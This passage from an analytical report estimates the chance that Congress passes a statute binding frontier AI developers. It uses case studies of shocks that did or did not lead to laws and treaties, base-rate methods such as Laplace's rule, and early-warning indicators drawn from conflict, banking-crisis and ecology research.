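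| Control of Congress | Democratic Senate, Republican House | Democrats in both chambers |
| Republican senators needed if every Democrat voted yes | 5 | 10 |
| Time to the next federal election | 23 months | Under 6 months |

The membership row overstates Everytown's strength, since a "supporter" may have only signed up for emails. The revenue figures also come from years well before each shooting. Still, the gap between the two sides had clearly narrowed, while support for background checks had hardly changed. The balance of votes in the Senate had become worse for reformers.

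Three days after the Uvalde school shooting, *Why gun control laws don't pass Congress, despite majority public support* (McDermott and Jones, 2022) explained why gun control legislation fails, drawing on a decade of Senate defeats. The president signed a gun law 29 days later. McDermott and Jones, political scientists who study Congress and public opinion, wrote in The Conversation's *Gun reform finally passed Congress after almost three decades of failure* that they hadn't expected it.

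They gave four reasons for the change. Public attention rose instead of fading, and by mid-June 48% of people called gun control a top priority for Congress, close behind the economy at 51%. The negotiators kept to measures that gun owners also supported, such as closer checks on buyers under 21 and money for states that let judges take guns from dangerous people. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to win suburban voters in the November elections. The Democrats badly needed to pass something after their main spending bill stalled.

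A forecaster could have seen only some of this beforehand. Of the 15 Republican senators who voted yes, just two were up for re-election that year and four were retiring. The retirements were public before the shooting, so a forecaster could have counted the Republicans who no longer had to fear their own primary voters. McConnell's change of approach was much harder to predict, as was the decision by John Cornyn, a Texas Republican and firm supporter of gun rights, to open talks with the Democrat Chris Murphy within a week.

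Lohrmann (2025), in *Passing The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act*, compared Uvalde with five earlier massacres and found that the age and number of the victims and the timing of elections mattered. The victims' age and number can't explain why Uvalde led to a law and Sandy Hook didn't, because more children died at Sandy Hook and they were younger. Election timing explains the difference better, since Uvalde happened in a midterm year and Sandy Hook didn't, but Parkland also happened in a midterm year and led only to the small law on records.

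Advocates stress preparation. Sandy Hook Promise, a group founded by bereaved parents, says it had been discussing pieces of the bill with senators of both parties since 2021. In Connecticut Public's *One year later* (2023), a campaigner from the town credits years of meetings between constituents and Republicans. Advocates have an interest in claiming credit, and similar preparation before 2022 had produced no major law. But preparation would explain how senators could write a compromise in a month, and it fits Birkland's account of earthquakes.

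Granovetter's threshold model, in which people act once enough others do, helps explain how the gun deal won enough votes. The Rockefeller Institute's *Understanding the New Gun Policy Collision* describes a bipartisan group of 20 senators who worked out the deal. Ten were Republicans, the number needed to reach 60 votes, so none of them had to go first alone. After the deal became public, the Senate passed it 65 to 33.

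A forecaster who tracked gun bills by number would have had no warning from the one that became law in 2022, because until that June it was a bill to name a courthouse in Florida. The legislative history in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Law 117-159* (2022) lists a Senate vote on the bill in December 2021 and a defeat in the House in March 2022. In June the Senate replaced the text with the gun deal, and both chambers passed it within days.

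A crowd of forecasters predicted the outcome correctly, but only after the window had opened. Good Judgment Open posted *Will federal legislation mandating or enabling enhanced background checks for gun purchasers* (2022) after the senators announced their agreement, and the 41 participants' final forecast gave a law a 90% chance.

Even then, policy moved in both directions. In the same weeks, the Supreme Court issued a ruling that strengthened gun rights (Taddonio, 2022). Both changes would have fit the forecast "gun law will change in June 2022."

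### When shocks lead to international agreements

A treaty needs the consent of governments that the shock may not have affected. Three Mile Island alarmed people in many countries, and several governments sent observers or asked for the American reports. No treaty followed, because the fallout and the regulatory failures were confined to the United States and left other governments nothing to negotiate, even if they could learn from the accident.

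Seven years later, the Chernobyl explosion spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. This exposed a specific gap in the law, which gave states no general duty to warn their neighbours. Governments adopted two conventions in five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had members from both Cold War blocs, nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and voluntary guidelines on the same subjects as the conventions.

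The conventions dealt with warning and assistance, which required little of governments. A binding treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, was not adopted until 1994. After Fukushima in 2011, governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan, even though the accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl and the IAEA was still there. Treaties already covered the most obvious gaps by then, so there may have been less need for new ones.

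Scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, 28 months later, in September 1987. Counting from the announcement leaves out eleven years of earlier work, though the episode is often told as a story of alarm and quick response. Researchers had proposed how these chemicals destroy ozone in 1974, and governments had signed a framework convention two months before the announcement. The chemical company DuPont, once an opponent of regulation, came to support it as substitutes became available.

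Disease outbreaks have a weaker record of producing law. SARS in 2003 led governments to revise the International Health Regulations within about two years, but the Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to no new treaty. After COVID-19, governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the World Health Organization declared an emergency. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States stayed out of it.

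Across these cases, agreement came sooner when harm had crossed borders, its cause was clear, a trusted body could convene the parties, a workable remedy existed and the major powers saw some advantage in it. COVID-19 caused harm across borders and a trusted body could convene governments, but they disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. AI has no body with the standing and drafting capacity that the IAEA had in 1986, so agreement after an AI shock would probably take longer, or start with a narrow issue such as notification.

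These conditions come from the same few cases they explain, so we should expect them to fit well. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so even ten cases would leave at least 22 combinations unseen. Nobody can tell from this record which conditions are necessary and which merely happened to be present.

### What happens when a list contains only successes

People who argue that crises produce laws usually cite crises that did. Sputnik, Chernobyl and September 11 are easy to recall because governments acted after them, while crises that produced no law tend to be forgotten. If we deleted the three crises of that kind from the table, the chance of a law after a shock would appear to be 100%, and any feature the remaining seven shared would look like a cause.

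A list of successes alone can't show whether having a draft ready helps a law pass. Suppose laws followed ten of 100 shocks, and drafts were ready before eight of those ten and 72 of the other 90. Both rates are 80%, so drafts made no difference in this invented record. In the real table, six of the seven successes had at least a partial draft, as did two of the three failures. The difference is in the direction Kingdon's theory predicts, but reclassifying one or two cases would erase it.

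The overall success rate is just as uncertain. Even if the ten shocks were a random sample, seven laws out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The sample isn't random, because most of the shocks were included for being famous, and a shock's fame depends partly on what followed it.

The definition of a shock can change the rate even further. The Gun Violence Archive, which Seppälä cites, has counted over 3,650 mass shootings in the past decade, an average of more than one a day. Congress passed one major gun law in that time, a rate of less than one in 3,650. If only massacres on the scale of Sandy Hook, Parkland and Uvalde count, the rate becomes one in three. A forecaster could honestly report either rate, but they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

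The table does show that a deadlock of decades can end in a month, and that a bill with 90% support can fail even after the murder of 20 small children. A forecaster should therefore avoid probabilities near zero or one after a major shock. More precise estimates would require first choosing the shocks by a rule that ignores whether laws followed.

In a 2020 study that UCLA Anderson Review summarises, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin started from mass shootings and looked at how state gun laws changed afterwards. Seppälä reports that the only significant effect on state legislation was that Republican-led legislatures loosened their gun laws. Starting from a list of gun-control laws and looking for the tragedy behind each one would have missed this effect, because the list would have left out laws that loosened controls.

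## Base rates: how likely a window is in any given year

Congress has never put binding duties on developers of the most capable AI models, so a forecaster estimating the chance of such a statute in 2027 has no past cases to count. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* covered the broader class of federal laws, enacted before January 2026, that named AI and set binding requirements for AI systems or their development. Research funding, study committees and executive orders didn't count. The question's background also excluded the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, because it regulates what people publish rather than AI systems. No law met this test, so none met the stricter test of binding duties on developers of the most capable models. With four weeks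 of 2026 left, Congress still hasn't passed a law of that stricter kind, which makes four years without one since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. As late as 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys version

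Four years without a law is far too short a record to conclude that the annual rate is zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids that conclusion by, in effect, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After S successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S + 1)/(n + 2). Four years without a law therefore give a chance of (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 1/6, or about 17%, for the fifth.

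Laplace's rule assumes that, before any data arrive, every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is somewhat arbitrary, since a forecaster could instead spread belief evenly over the odds and get a different answer. The scientist Harold Jeffreys devised a starting assumption that gives the same result on either scale. It adds half a success and half a failure to the record, which makes the chance 0.5/(n + 1) after n years without a window, or 10% after four. This is lower than Laplace's figure because Jeffreys gave more initial weight to probabilities close to 0 and 1, so a run of failures lowers the estimate faster.

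Both rules give the first trial a 50% chance, which is why *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that Laplace's version usually overestimates the chance of events that have never happened. Applied when ChatGPT came out, Laplace's rule would have given a federal statute a 50% chance within one year and an 80% chance within four. The Jeffreys version would have given 50% and 73%. Few people who had watched Congress deal with a new technology would have put the chances that high.

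### Where to start counting

The count in the formulas can begin before ChatGPT. The research field dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023) dates the first federal law on AI to January 2021, when the annual defence act set up a national AI initiative.

| Start of the count | Empty years | Laplace | Jeffreys |
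|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| First federal AI law, January 2021 | 6 | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 17% | 10% |
| New Congress, January 2027 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The start date matters so much because the number of empty years is the only data in the calculation. In a record with 20 laws, adding some early years without any would change the estimate a little, but here it can change the estimate by a factor of 12. The last row restarts the count in January, on the assumption that the midterm elections made earlier years irrelevant. That leaves no data, so the estimate is just the formula's starting assumption.

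A year belongs in the count if Congress could plausibly have passed the statute that year. In 1975 it could not have, because the models to be regulated didn't exist and no one was asking for a law. That is a reason not to start the count in 1956. But starting in 2022 gives a biased sample, because forecasters chose that date after seeing the burst of interest that makes a law look possible.

Changing the unit of time causes a similar problem. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If a decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade. If each year is a trial, the same evidence gives 52%. They solve this by treating time as continuous and assuming that events arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. After T years without an event,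 the chance of none in the next t years is then 1/(1 + t/T). For the AI statute, this gives a 20% chance of a law in the next year and 50% in the next four, whether the forecaster counts in days or decades.

This formula doesn't depend on the unit, but it does depend on the start date, since 70 empty years still give 1.4%. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that it performs poorly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. Federal legislation fits that description, so 20% is probably too high.

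Davidson (2021) addresses both problems in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report on when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do virtually any mental task that a human can). Davidson has the forecaster choose the start date openly and supply a sensible chance of success in the first year, instead of accepting 50%. If f is that chance and v is the number of imaginary successes, the chance of success in the next year, after n years without one, is v/(v/f + n). Setting f to 50% gives Laplace's rule when v is 1 and the Jeffreys version when v is 0.5.

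Suppose a forecaster gives the first year a 5% chance and keeps v at 1. After four years without a window, the estimate is 1/(20 + 4), or 4.2%, and after 70 it is 1/(20 + 70), or 1.1%. The choice of start date now changes the estimate by a factor of less than four, because a low first-year chance already allows for a long wait. The choice of inputs still matters a good deal. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 was about 8%, but other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

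Davidson also considered giving some probability to the event being impossible. Laplace's rule can't do this, because it implies that anything with a fixed yearly chance will happen eventually. Congress may never pass a statute of this kind, perhaps because states, courts or regulators address the same problems first, and a forecaster looking decades ahead should give some probability to that.

### Choosing a reference class

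The first-year chance has to be estimated from other cases, and bills are the easiest to count. Members of the 118th Congress (2023–2024) introduced nearly 19,000 bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 274 public laws, so about 1.4% of the bills became law. POPVOX (2011) put the share of bills that Congress passed at about 5% in the years after 1999.

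The chance that one bill passes is a poor guide to the chance that any bill on its subject passes. If members introduced 100 bills on frontier AI, and each had an independent 1.4% chance, at least one would pass about 76% of the time. But the bills aren't independent, because most compete for the same votes and floor time, and one hostile leader or a veto threat can stop them all. Many bills that pass are also unlike an AI law. Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck* reports that 32% of the laws from the 2019–2020 Congress were ceremonial, such as those that rename post offices.

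The number of laws has fallen too, from an average of about 828 per Congress in the 1950s to 355 across the five Congresses before the 118th, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024). But a count of laws understates how many subjects Congress acts on, because Congress now packs many measures into a few very large bills. Brookings' *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024) shows that the average statute grew from 1.8 pages in 1955–1956 to about 24 in 2021–2022. In April 2024, for example, a $95 billion foreign aid package included a measure, added by House Republicans, to ban the social media app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session*.

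Major technology laws are a closer comparison. In the 1990s Congress passed the Telecommunications Act (1996), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998). So far in the 2020s it has passed at least the TikTok law and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Three a decade is a reasonable rough rate for laws that put new duties on technology companies, though it depends on which laws count as major. If such laws are passed at random times at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If one in five of them concerned the most capable AI models, which is a guess, the yearly chance of at least one such AI law would be about 6%.

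The delay between a technology's arrival and its first federal safety or licensing statute gives another estimate.

| Technology | Start of the count | First such statute | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons | First test, 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 1 |
| Radio broadcasting | First commercial station, 1920 | Radio Act, 1927 | 6 |
| Powered flight | Wright brothers, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 22 |
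| Mass-market cars | Ford Model T, 1908 | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966 | 58 |
| Recombinant DNA | First experiments, 1973 | None | 53 so far |

The average delay for the four technologies with a statute is about 22 years, but that figure excludes recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), which got federal research guidelines instead of a statute. A better method is to divide the number of laws by all the years in which a law could have come. Four laws in 140 years is a rate of about 2.9% a year. The rate is sensitive to which technologies are counted, and leaving out cars and DNA would raise it to about 10%. The five technologies are also all famous, and no rule determined which ones went on the list.

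*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) uses wars to show how much the choice of reference class can matter. The chance that two random countries will fight in a given year is close to zero, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. But 17% of international crises since 1945 reached full-scale war, and an analyst watching troops gather at a border should start from that figure. Frontier AI likewise differs from the average subject of a bill, because leaders of both parties are already arguing about it in public. But they haven't scheduled a floor vote on it, and a subject with a scheduled vote would be the closer equivalent of Rao's crises.

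The better comparisons therefore suggest a yearly chance of roughly 3% to 10% before any adjustment for current politics. The upper end seems more reasonable for AI, given the attention it gets, but specialist opinion points lower. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risk seemed unlikely within five to ten years. The chance of a statute within ten years would be 65% at a yearly rate of 10%, and 26% at 3%. Part of the gap between the 10% rate and the specialists' view comes from the definition, because a law could bind frontier developers without being comprehensive. The rest is a reason to treat 10% as a high estimate.

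### From one year to several

If the hazard rate is h in every year, the chance that no law passes in T years is (1 − h)^T, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − h)^T. At 10% a year, this gives 41% over five years. Adding the yearly figures would give 50%, which is too high because it double-counts futures in which laws pass in more than one year. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use the same formula for nuclear war, where a 1% yearly risk becomes 63.4% over a century, and note that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks build up.

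The 41% is for a forecaster who is certain that the rate is 10% and would keep it there through five empty years. A forecaster using the Jeffreys version also starts at 10% but is uncertain of the rate, and so would lower the estimate after each empty year, to 8.3%, 7.1%, 6.3% and 5.6%. That gives 32% over the five years. Two people can therefore agree about 2027 and differ by nine percentage points about 2027 through 2031, only because one is surer of the rate.

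The formula also shows how much a forecast with a fixed deadline should fall when nothing happens. On the prediction exchange Kalshi, traders can bet on whether a law regulating AI will pass by 1 January 2027. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed a price equivalent to a 32% chance in March 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed 17% in June. At a constant rate, time alone would have cut 32% to about 25%, which is roughly half the drop. The rest may be noise, because people had traded only about $7,100 in this market by June, so a single modest bet could have moved the price.

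### Quiet years and active years

A constant rate is hard to defend when policy on a subject stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly. Samuel Hammond made this objection in a 2023 article from the Foundation for American Innovation, accepting that "no change" was usually the best single guess about Congress but arguing that base rates obscure the possibility of sudden action. In 2020, for example, Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Hammond backed the argument with a bet on major AI legislation by 10 January 2025, risking $800 to win $400, which made sense only for someone who put the chance above 67%. The date passed without a broad federal AI statute. That counts against Hammond's estimate, but one miss is weak evidence about whether the chance varies from year to year.

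A simple way to include such variation is to suppose that Congress is in one of two states. In the quiet state the chance of a statute is 5% a year, and in the active state it is 55%. If there is a 90% chance that the state is quiet and a 10% chance that it is active, the overall chance is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 4.5% + 5.5% = 10%. In this invented example, more than half of the total comes from the active state, even though Congress is probably not in it, and a single rate would hide this.

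Suppose a year then goes by without a law. Of every 100 possible histories, 90 were quiet at the start and 10 were active. A law passes in 4.5 of the quiet ones and 5.5 of the active ones, which leaves 85.5 quiet and 4.5 active histories without a law. The chance that the state is active has therefore fallen from 10% to 4.5/90, or 5%. If the state hasn't changed since, the chance of a law in the following year is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 55%, or 7.5%.

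A signal can move the estimate much further than an empty year does. If news raised the chance of the active state from 10% to 50%, the chance of a law within the year would be 30%. To justify the increase to 50%, such news would have to be nine times as common in active years as in quiet ones.

The events of September 2026 show how hard this is to judge at the time. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action, but according to NPR the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Within two weeks, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only step Congress could plausibly take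 before the election was a fairly toothless measure on electricity costs. The push for a vote justified some increase in the forecast probability, but not to 50% while Johnson, who controlled the House floor, was against acting.

States can also change from one year to the next. Suppose that half of active spells end each year and one quiet year in eighteen turns active, which keeps the long-run share of active years at 10%. After one year without a law, the chance of a law the next year then falls from 10% to 8.9%, instead of to 7.5% as it would if states never changed. After many empty years it levels off at about 8.6%, whereas with fixed states it would keep falling towards 5%. Empty years are therefore weaker evidence about the next year when the state can change. The last four empty years can't rule out an active state in 2027, because a new Congress will be sitting. They make it very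 unlikely that Congress has been active the whole time since 2022, because the chance of four empty years in a row at 55% a year is only about 4%.

### Adjusting for the election calendar

Congress passes far more laws late in its two-year term than early. The 118th Congress passed 240 of its 274 laws in the second session, and the 117th passed 281 of its 362 in the second session, according to the National Archives' *117th Congress*. Only 18% of the two Congresses' laws came in the first year of a term. The 118th had an unusually bad start, since House Republicans needed 15 ballots to elect a speaker and later left the post empty for three weeks. But the next Congress was slow as well, with 32 public laws in the first seven months of 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025).

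Many of the late laws come after the November election, when the outgoing members meet in a lame-duck session. Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* counts such sessions in 12 of the 32 Congresses between 1935 and 1998, and in all 13 since. Pew Research Center found that these sessions once produced about a fifth of the laws of the Congresses that held them, but the share reached 38% in the 2013–2014 Congress and 44% in the 2019–2020 one. It was higher still in the 118th Congress. Roll Call had counted 106 laws by 23 October 2024, so 168 of the 274, or 61%, came after that date.

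A forecaster can apply this to the AI statute by keeping the total chance for a Congress fixed and dividing it unevenly between the two years. At 10% a year, the chance over the next Congress is 19%. If the risk followed the 18% and 82% split of all laws, the chance would be about 4% in the first year and, if no law had passed by then, 16% in the second. That split is probably too uneven, because many late bills are ceremonial and presidents often get their main laws passed early. A split halfway between that and an even one gives about 7% and 13%. Without this adjustment, a forecaster who expected 10% in 2027 and saw no law pass would lower the estimate for 2028, even though a law is more likely in the second year of a Congress.

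The three tests for an opening also need different calendars. Committees can vote on a bill in the first spring of a Congress, so an early rise in committee activity is normal and should raise the estimate for a statute only a little. Pew Research Center and Roll Call both link higher output to one party controlling both Congress and the presidency, which won't be the case in the next Congress. With a president who opposes regulation holding a veto until January 2029, the 19% should probably come down, and some of that probability should move to the Congress that follows.

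### After the first law

The calculations so far stop when a statute passes. Even if one law did nothing to cause another, the first would be evidence that the yearly chance was higher than it had seemed. If Congress passes a frontier AI statute in 2027, the Jeffreys version will have one success in five years, and its estimate for a further statute in 2028 will be 1.5/6, or 25%. If Congress passes none in 2027, the estimate will be 8.3%. The two-state model gives a similar answer. A law raises the chance that Congress is in the active state from 10% to 55%, and the chance of another law the following year to 32.5% if the state persists.

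One AI law can also lead to another. It creates officials who write reports and ask for more powers, and legislators see that they can vote for AI rules without ending their careers. It may contain mistakes that companies and campaigners both want Congress to correct. If it overrides state laws only temporarily, as the Obernolte–Trahan bill would, companies that rely on the override would have a strong reason to seek a new law before it expires.

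Suppose a first law raises the yearly chance of another from 10% to 30%, and half of the increase wears off each year. The chances in the next three years are then 30%, 20% and 15%, so the chance of at least one more law in that time is about 52%, compared with 27% at a steady 10%. How quickly the increase wears off is mostly guesswork, and a law can also reduce pressure for another by persuading people that Congress has dealt with the problem. American gun laws fit both possibilities, since two major ones passed in consecutive years and the next came 28 years later.

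## Early-warning studies of wars, financial crises and tipping points

A base rate is a starting point for a forecast, but it barely changes from month to month. To revise the forecast during a quiet period, a forecaster needs an indicator and some idea of how often it has been right. No such record exists for AI policy, because Congress has never passed the kind of statute in question. Researchers who study civil wars, banking crises and collapsing ecosystems have far more events to work with, and some have tested their indicators rigorously.

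### Scoring an alarm

Suppose an alarm either sounds or stays silent each year. Precision is the share of alarms that come before an event, and recall is the share of events that come after an alarm. A false alarm is one not followed by an event within the stated time, and the false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful years in which the alarm sounded. Recall is easy to raise by making the alarm more sensitive, but an alarm that sounds every year has perfect recall and doesn't help predict when events will happen.

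Most indicators produce a score rather than a yes or no. Researchers often grade these indicators by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the researcher lowers the score needed to trigger an alarm. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

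The AUC does not depend on how rare the event is, so it can make a weak alarm look strong. Suppose an alarm has 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate. If the event happens in 10% of years, over 1,000 years the alarm sounds before 80 of the 100 events and in 180 of the 900 other years, so its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 31%. If the event happens in only 0.2% of years, over 100,000 years the same alarm sounds before 160 of the 200 events and in 19,960 of the 99,800 other years, so its precision is 0.8%.

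The most useful figure for updating a forecast is the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. Here it is 4, meaning the alarm is four times as likely to sound when an event follows as when none does. When the alarm sounds, the forecaster multiplies the odds of an event by this ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so the new odds are 4 to 9, which is again 31%.

### Outbreaks of violence

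*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) used more than 4 million newspaper articles to forecast outbreaks of violence in about 190 countries. It counted an outbreak whenever a country went from a month without deaths in armed conflict to a month with at least one, which gave 2,112 outbreaks.

Most of these outbreaks were relapses, and almost 90% came within two years of the previous conflict. The chance that killing resumes in the following month is near 40% just after a conflict stops, about 0.5% after two years of peace and about 0.2% after ten.

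A model can therefore score very well using only the time since the last conflict death, but anyone who works on these countries already knows that. Governments would most like warning of conflict in a country that has been peaceful for a decade, and Mueller and Rauh call predicting this the hard problem. They scored their models on all countries together and again on only those with no conflict deaths for ten years.

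| What the model used | AUC, all countries | AUC, ten years without deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history alone | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text alone | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

History had almost no predictive value in the hard cases, where all the remaining accuracy came from the news. For outbreaks within the next year, instead of the next month, the combined model scored 0.96 overall and 0.73 in the hard cases.

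The articles came from three newspapers and two news services. Software grouped their words into 30 topics, based on which words tend to appear together, and calculated each topic's share of each country's coverage every month. A second program, a random forest, averaged the predictions of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no splits. Mueller and Rauh trained it on all the data up to a given month, forecast the next month, added that month's data and repeated this from February 2005 to August 2020. No forecast used data from the month it predicted or later, so this is a much better test than fitting a model to the whole record and measuring how well it fits.

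Some of the useful topics were about violence. Before outbreaks in long-peaceful countries, newspapers gave terrorism almost twice the share of coverage it got in peaceful months. Ordinary subjects were also informative, and an analyst who counted only articles about violence would have missed them. Stories about trade, transport, the economy and international relations took up less space before outbreaks. In countries recovering from a war, growing coverage of trade and finance marked a return to stability, and the model could use it to avoid false alarms.

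Even so, most alarms were false. With the alarm set at a monthly risk of 4.7%, about 16% of alarms came just before an outbreak, compared with about 3% of all peaceful months. That share would be lower still in long-peaceful countries, because outbreaks there are rare.

The estimated risk in Lesotho rose during a political crisis in 2014 that included gunfire and talk of a coup, but the conflict data recorded no outbreak, so it counts as a false alarm. The model missed the outbreak in Belarus in August 2020. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the risk stayed above the alarm level for a long time before violence began. On Conflict Forecast, the public website where they post their estimates, Mueller and Rauh warn that the automated scores will include errors that a country expert wouldn't make.

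### Credit booms and banking crises

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) argues that financial crises are predictable, contrary to Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who led the American response to the 2008 crisis and have all described such crises as unpredictable. The study covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, with 50 crises among them, and examines how debt and asset prices had changed over the preceding three years.

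Debt growth alone was a modest guide to crises. A one-standard-deviation rise in private debt relative to GDP added about 5 percentage points to the chance of a crisis within three years. Fast debt growth combined with fast-rising asset prices was much more informative. Greenwood and colleagues placed a country in the business "red zone" if business debt growth was in the top fifth of their sample and share price growth was in the top third. They defined a household red zone the same way, using household debt and house prices. A crisis followed within three years in 45% of business red-zone cases and 37% of household red-zone cases, compared with about 7% in normal times.

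They also tried a looser "yellow zone", with debt growth in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from their figures, and the last column shows how each ratio would change a 10% forecast.

| Alarm | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | A 10% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and household red zones together | 79% | 16% | 3% | 5.5 | 38% |
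| Business red zone | 45% | 40% | 11% | 3.7 | 29% |
| Household red zone | 37% | 48% | 16% | 3.1 | 25% |
| Either red zone | 36% | 64% | 21% | 3.0 | 25% |
| Either yellow zone | 20% | 82% | 59% | 1.4 | 13% |

If either red zone counts as a warning, 18 of the 50 crises came without one. The yellow zone catches nine of those 18, but it also signals a warning in most quiet years, so it should barely change a forecast. Seven of the nine crises that the yellow zone also missed came soon after an earlier crisis, before debt and prices had time to build up again.

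These indicators are good by the standards of social science but fall well short of certainty. In the two-state model of Congress, with active years and quiet years, a signal needed a likelihood ratio of nine to raise the chance of an active year from 10% to 50%, and none of the alarms in the table reaches that level. A forecaster who raises a probability from 10% to 50% because of one worrying indicator is treating it as stronger evidence than any indicator Greenwood and colleagues found in six decades of financial data.

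The crises were also slow to arrive. A country in the business red zone had a 13% chance of a crisis within one year and 45% within three. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. A forecaster who took the signal in 2002 to mean a crash in 2003 would have been wrong, and might well have stopped trusting the signal shortly before the crisis began.

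A country's risk also depended on how many other countries were in a red zone. In 2007 Germany was far from both zones, but 33% of the countries in the sample were in the business zone and 36% were in the household zone. When Greenwood and colleagues included these shares, they estimated Germany's chance of a crisis within three years at 37%, and it had one in 2008.

There are reasons to discount these results a little. Crises cluster, so the countries hit in the wave of 2007 and 2008 are not fully independent cases. The 79% precision in the top row rests on only 19 country-years, eight of them from Japan, Spain and Iceland during three well-known booms. The cut-offs for "top fifth" and "top third" also come from the full record, which a forecaster in 1990 would not have had. Results were similar when Greenwood and colleagues recalculated the cut-offs each year from past data, but weaker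 when they fixed them using only data from before 2000.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

Researchers who study wars and banks need to know which variables to collect. A 2009 review in *Nature*, by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, raised the possibility of warnings that don't require this knowledge. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011), by one of those colleagues, reproduces the review and explains the idea with shallow lakes. Water plants keep a lake clear, and clear water lets the plants grow, so the lake can absorb a lot of fertiliser run-off with little visible change. Beyond some threshold, the plants fail and the lake turns murky. Cutting the run-off back to its earlier level then doesn't make the lake clear again.

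The lake is like a ball resting in a valley. As the run-off increases, the valley gets shallower and the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom after a small nudge, which is called critical slowing down. This slowing appears well before the ball escapes, even though the ball's position barely changes until then.

A simple equation shows why a system recovers more slowly as it nears a tipping point. Suppose the state x changes at the rate γ(x − a)(x − b), where γ is positive and b is larger than a. The system is stable at a, but if x passes b, it grows without limit. A small disturbance ε from a changes at the rate −γ(b − a)ε, so it shrinks more slowly when the gap between a and b is smaller. With γ = 1 and a gap of 1, the disturbance halves in 0.7 units of time. With a gap of 0.1, that takes 7 units. When the gap closes, the recovery rate falls to zero.

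Weather and other events constantly disturb lakes, so researchers can look for slow recovery without disturbing a lake themselves. When recovery is slow, old disturbances linger while new ones arrive, which makes each reading more like the one before (higher autocorrelation) and spreads the readings more widely (higher variance). If a share ρ of each disturbance survives to the next reading, the variance is σ²/(1 − ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the new disturbances. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large.

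The early evidence was encouraging. Dakos and colleagues examined eight abrupt changes in ancient climate and found that autocorrelation had risen before all of them. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes an experiment in which researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

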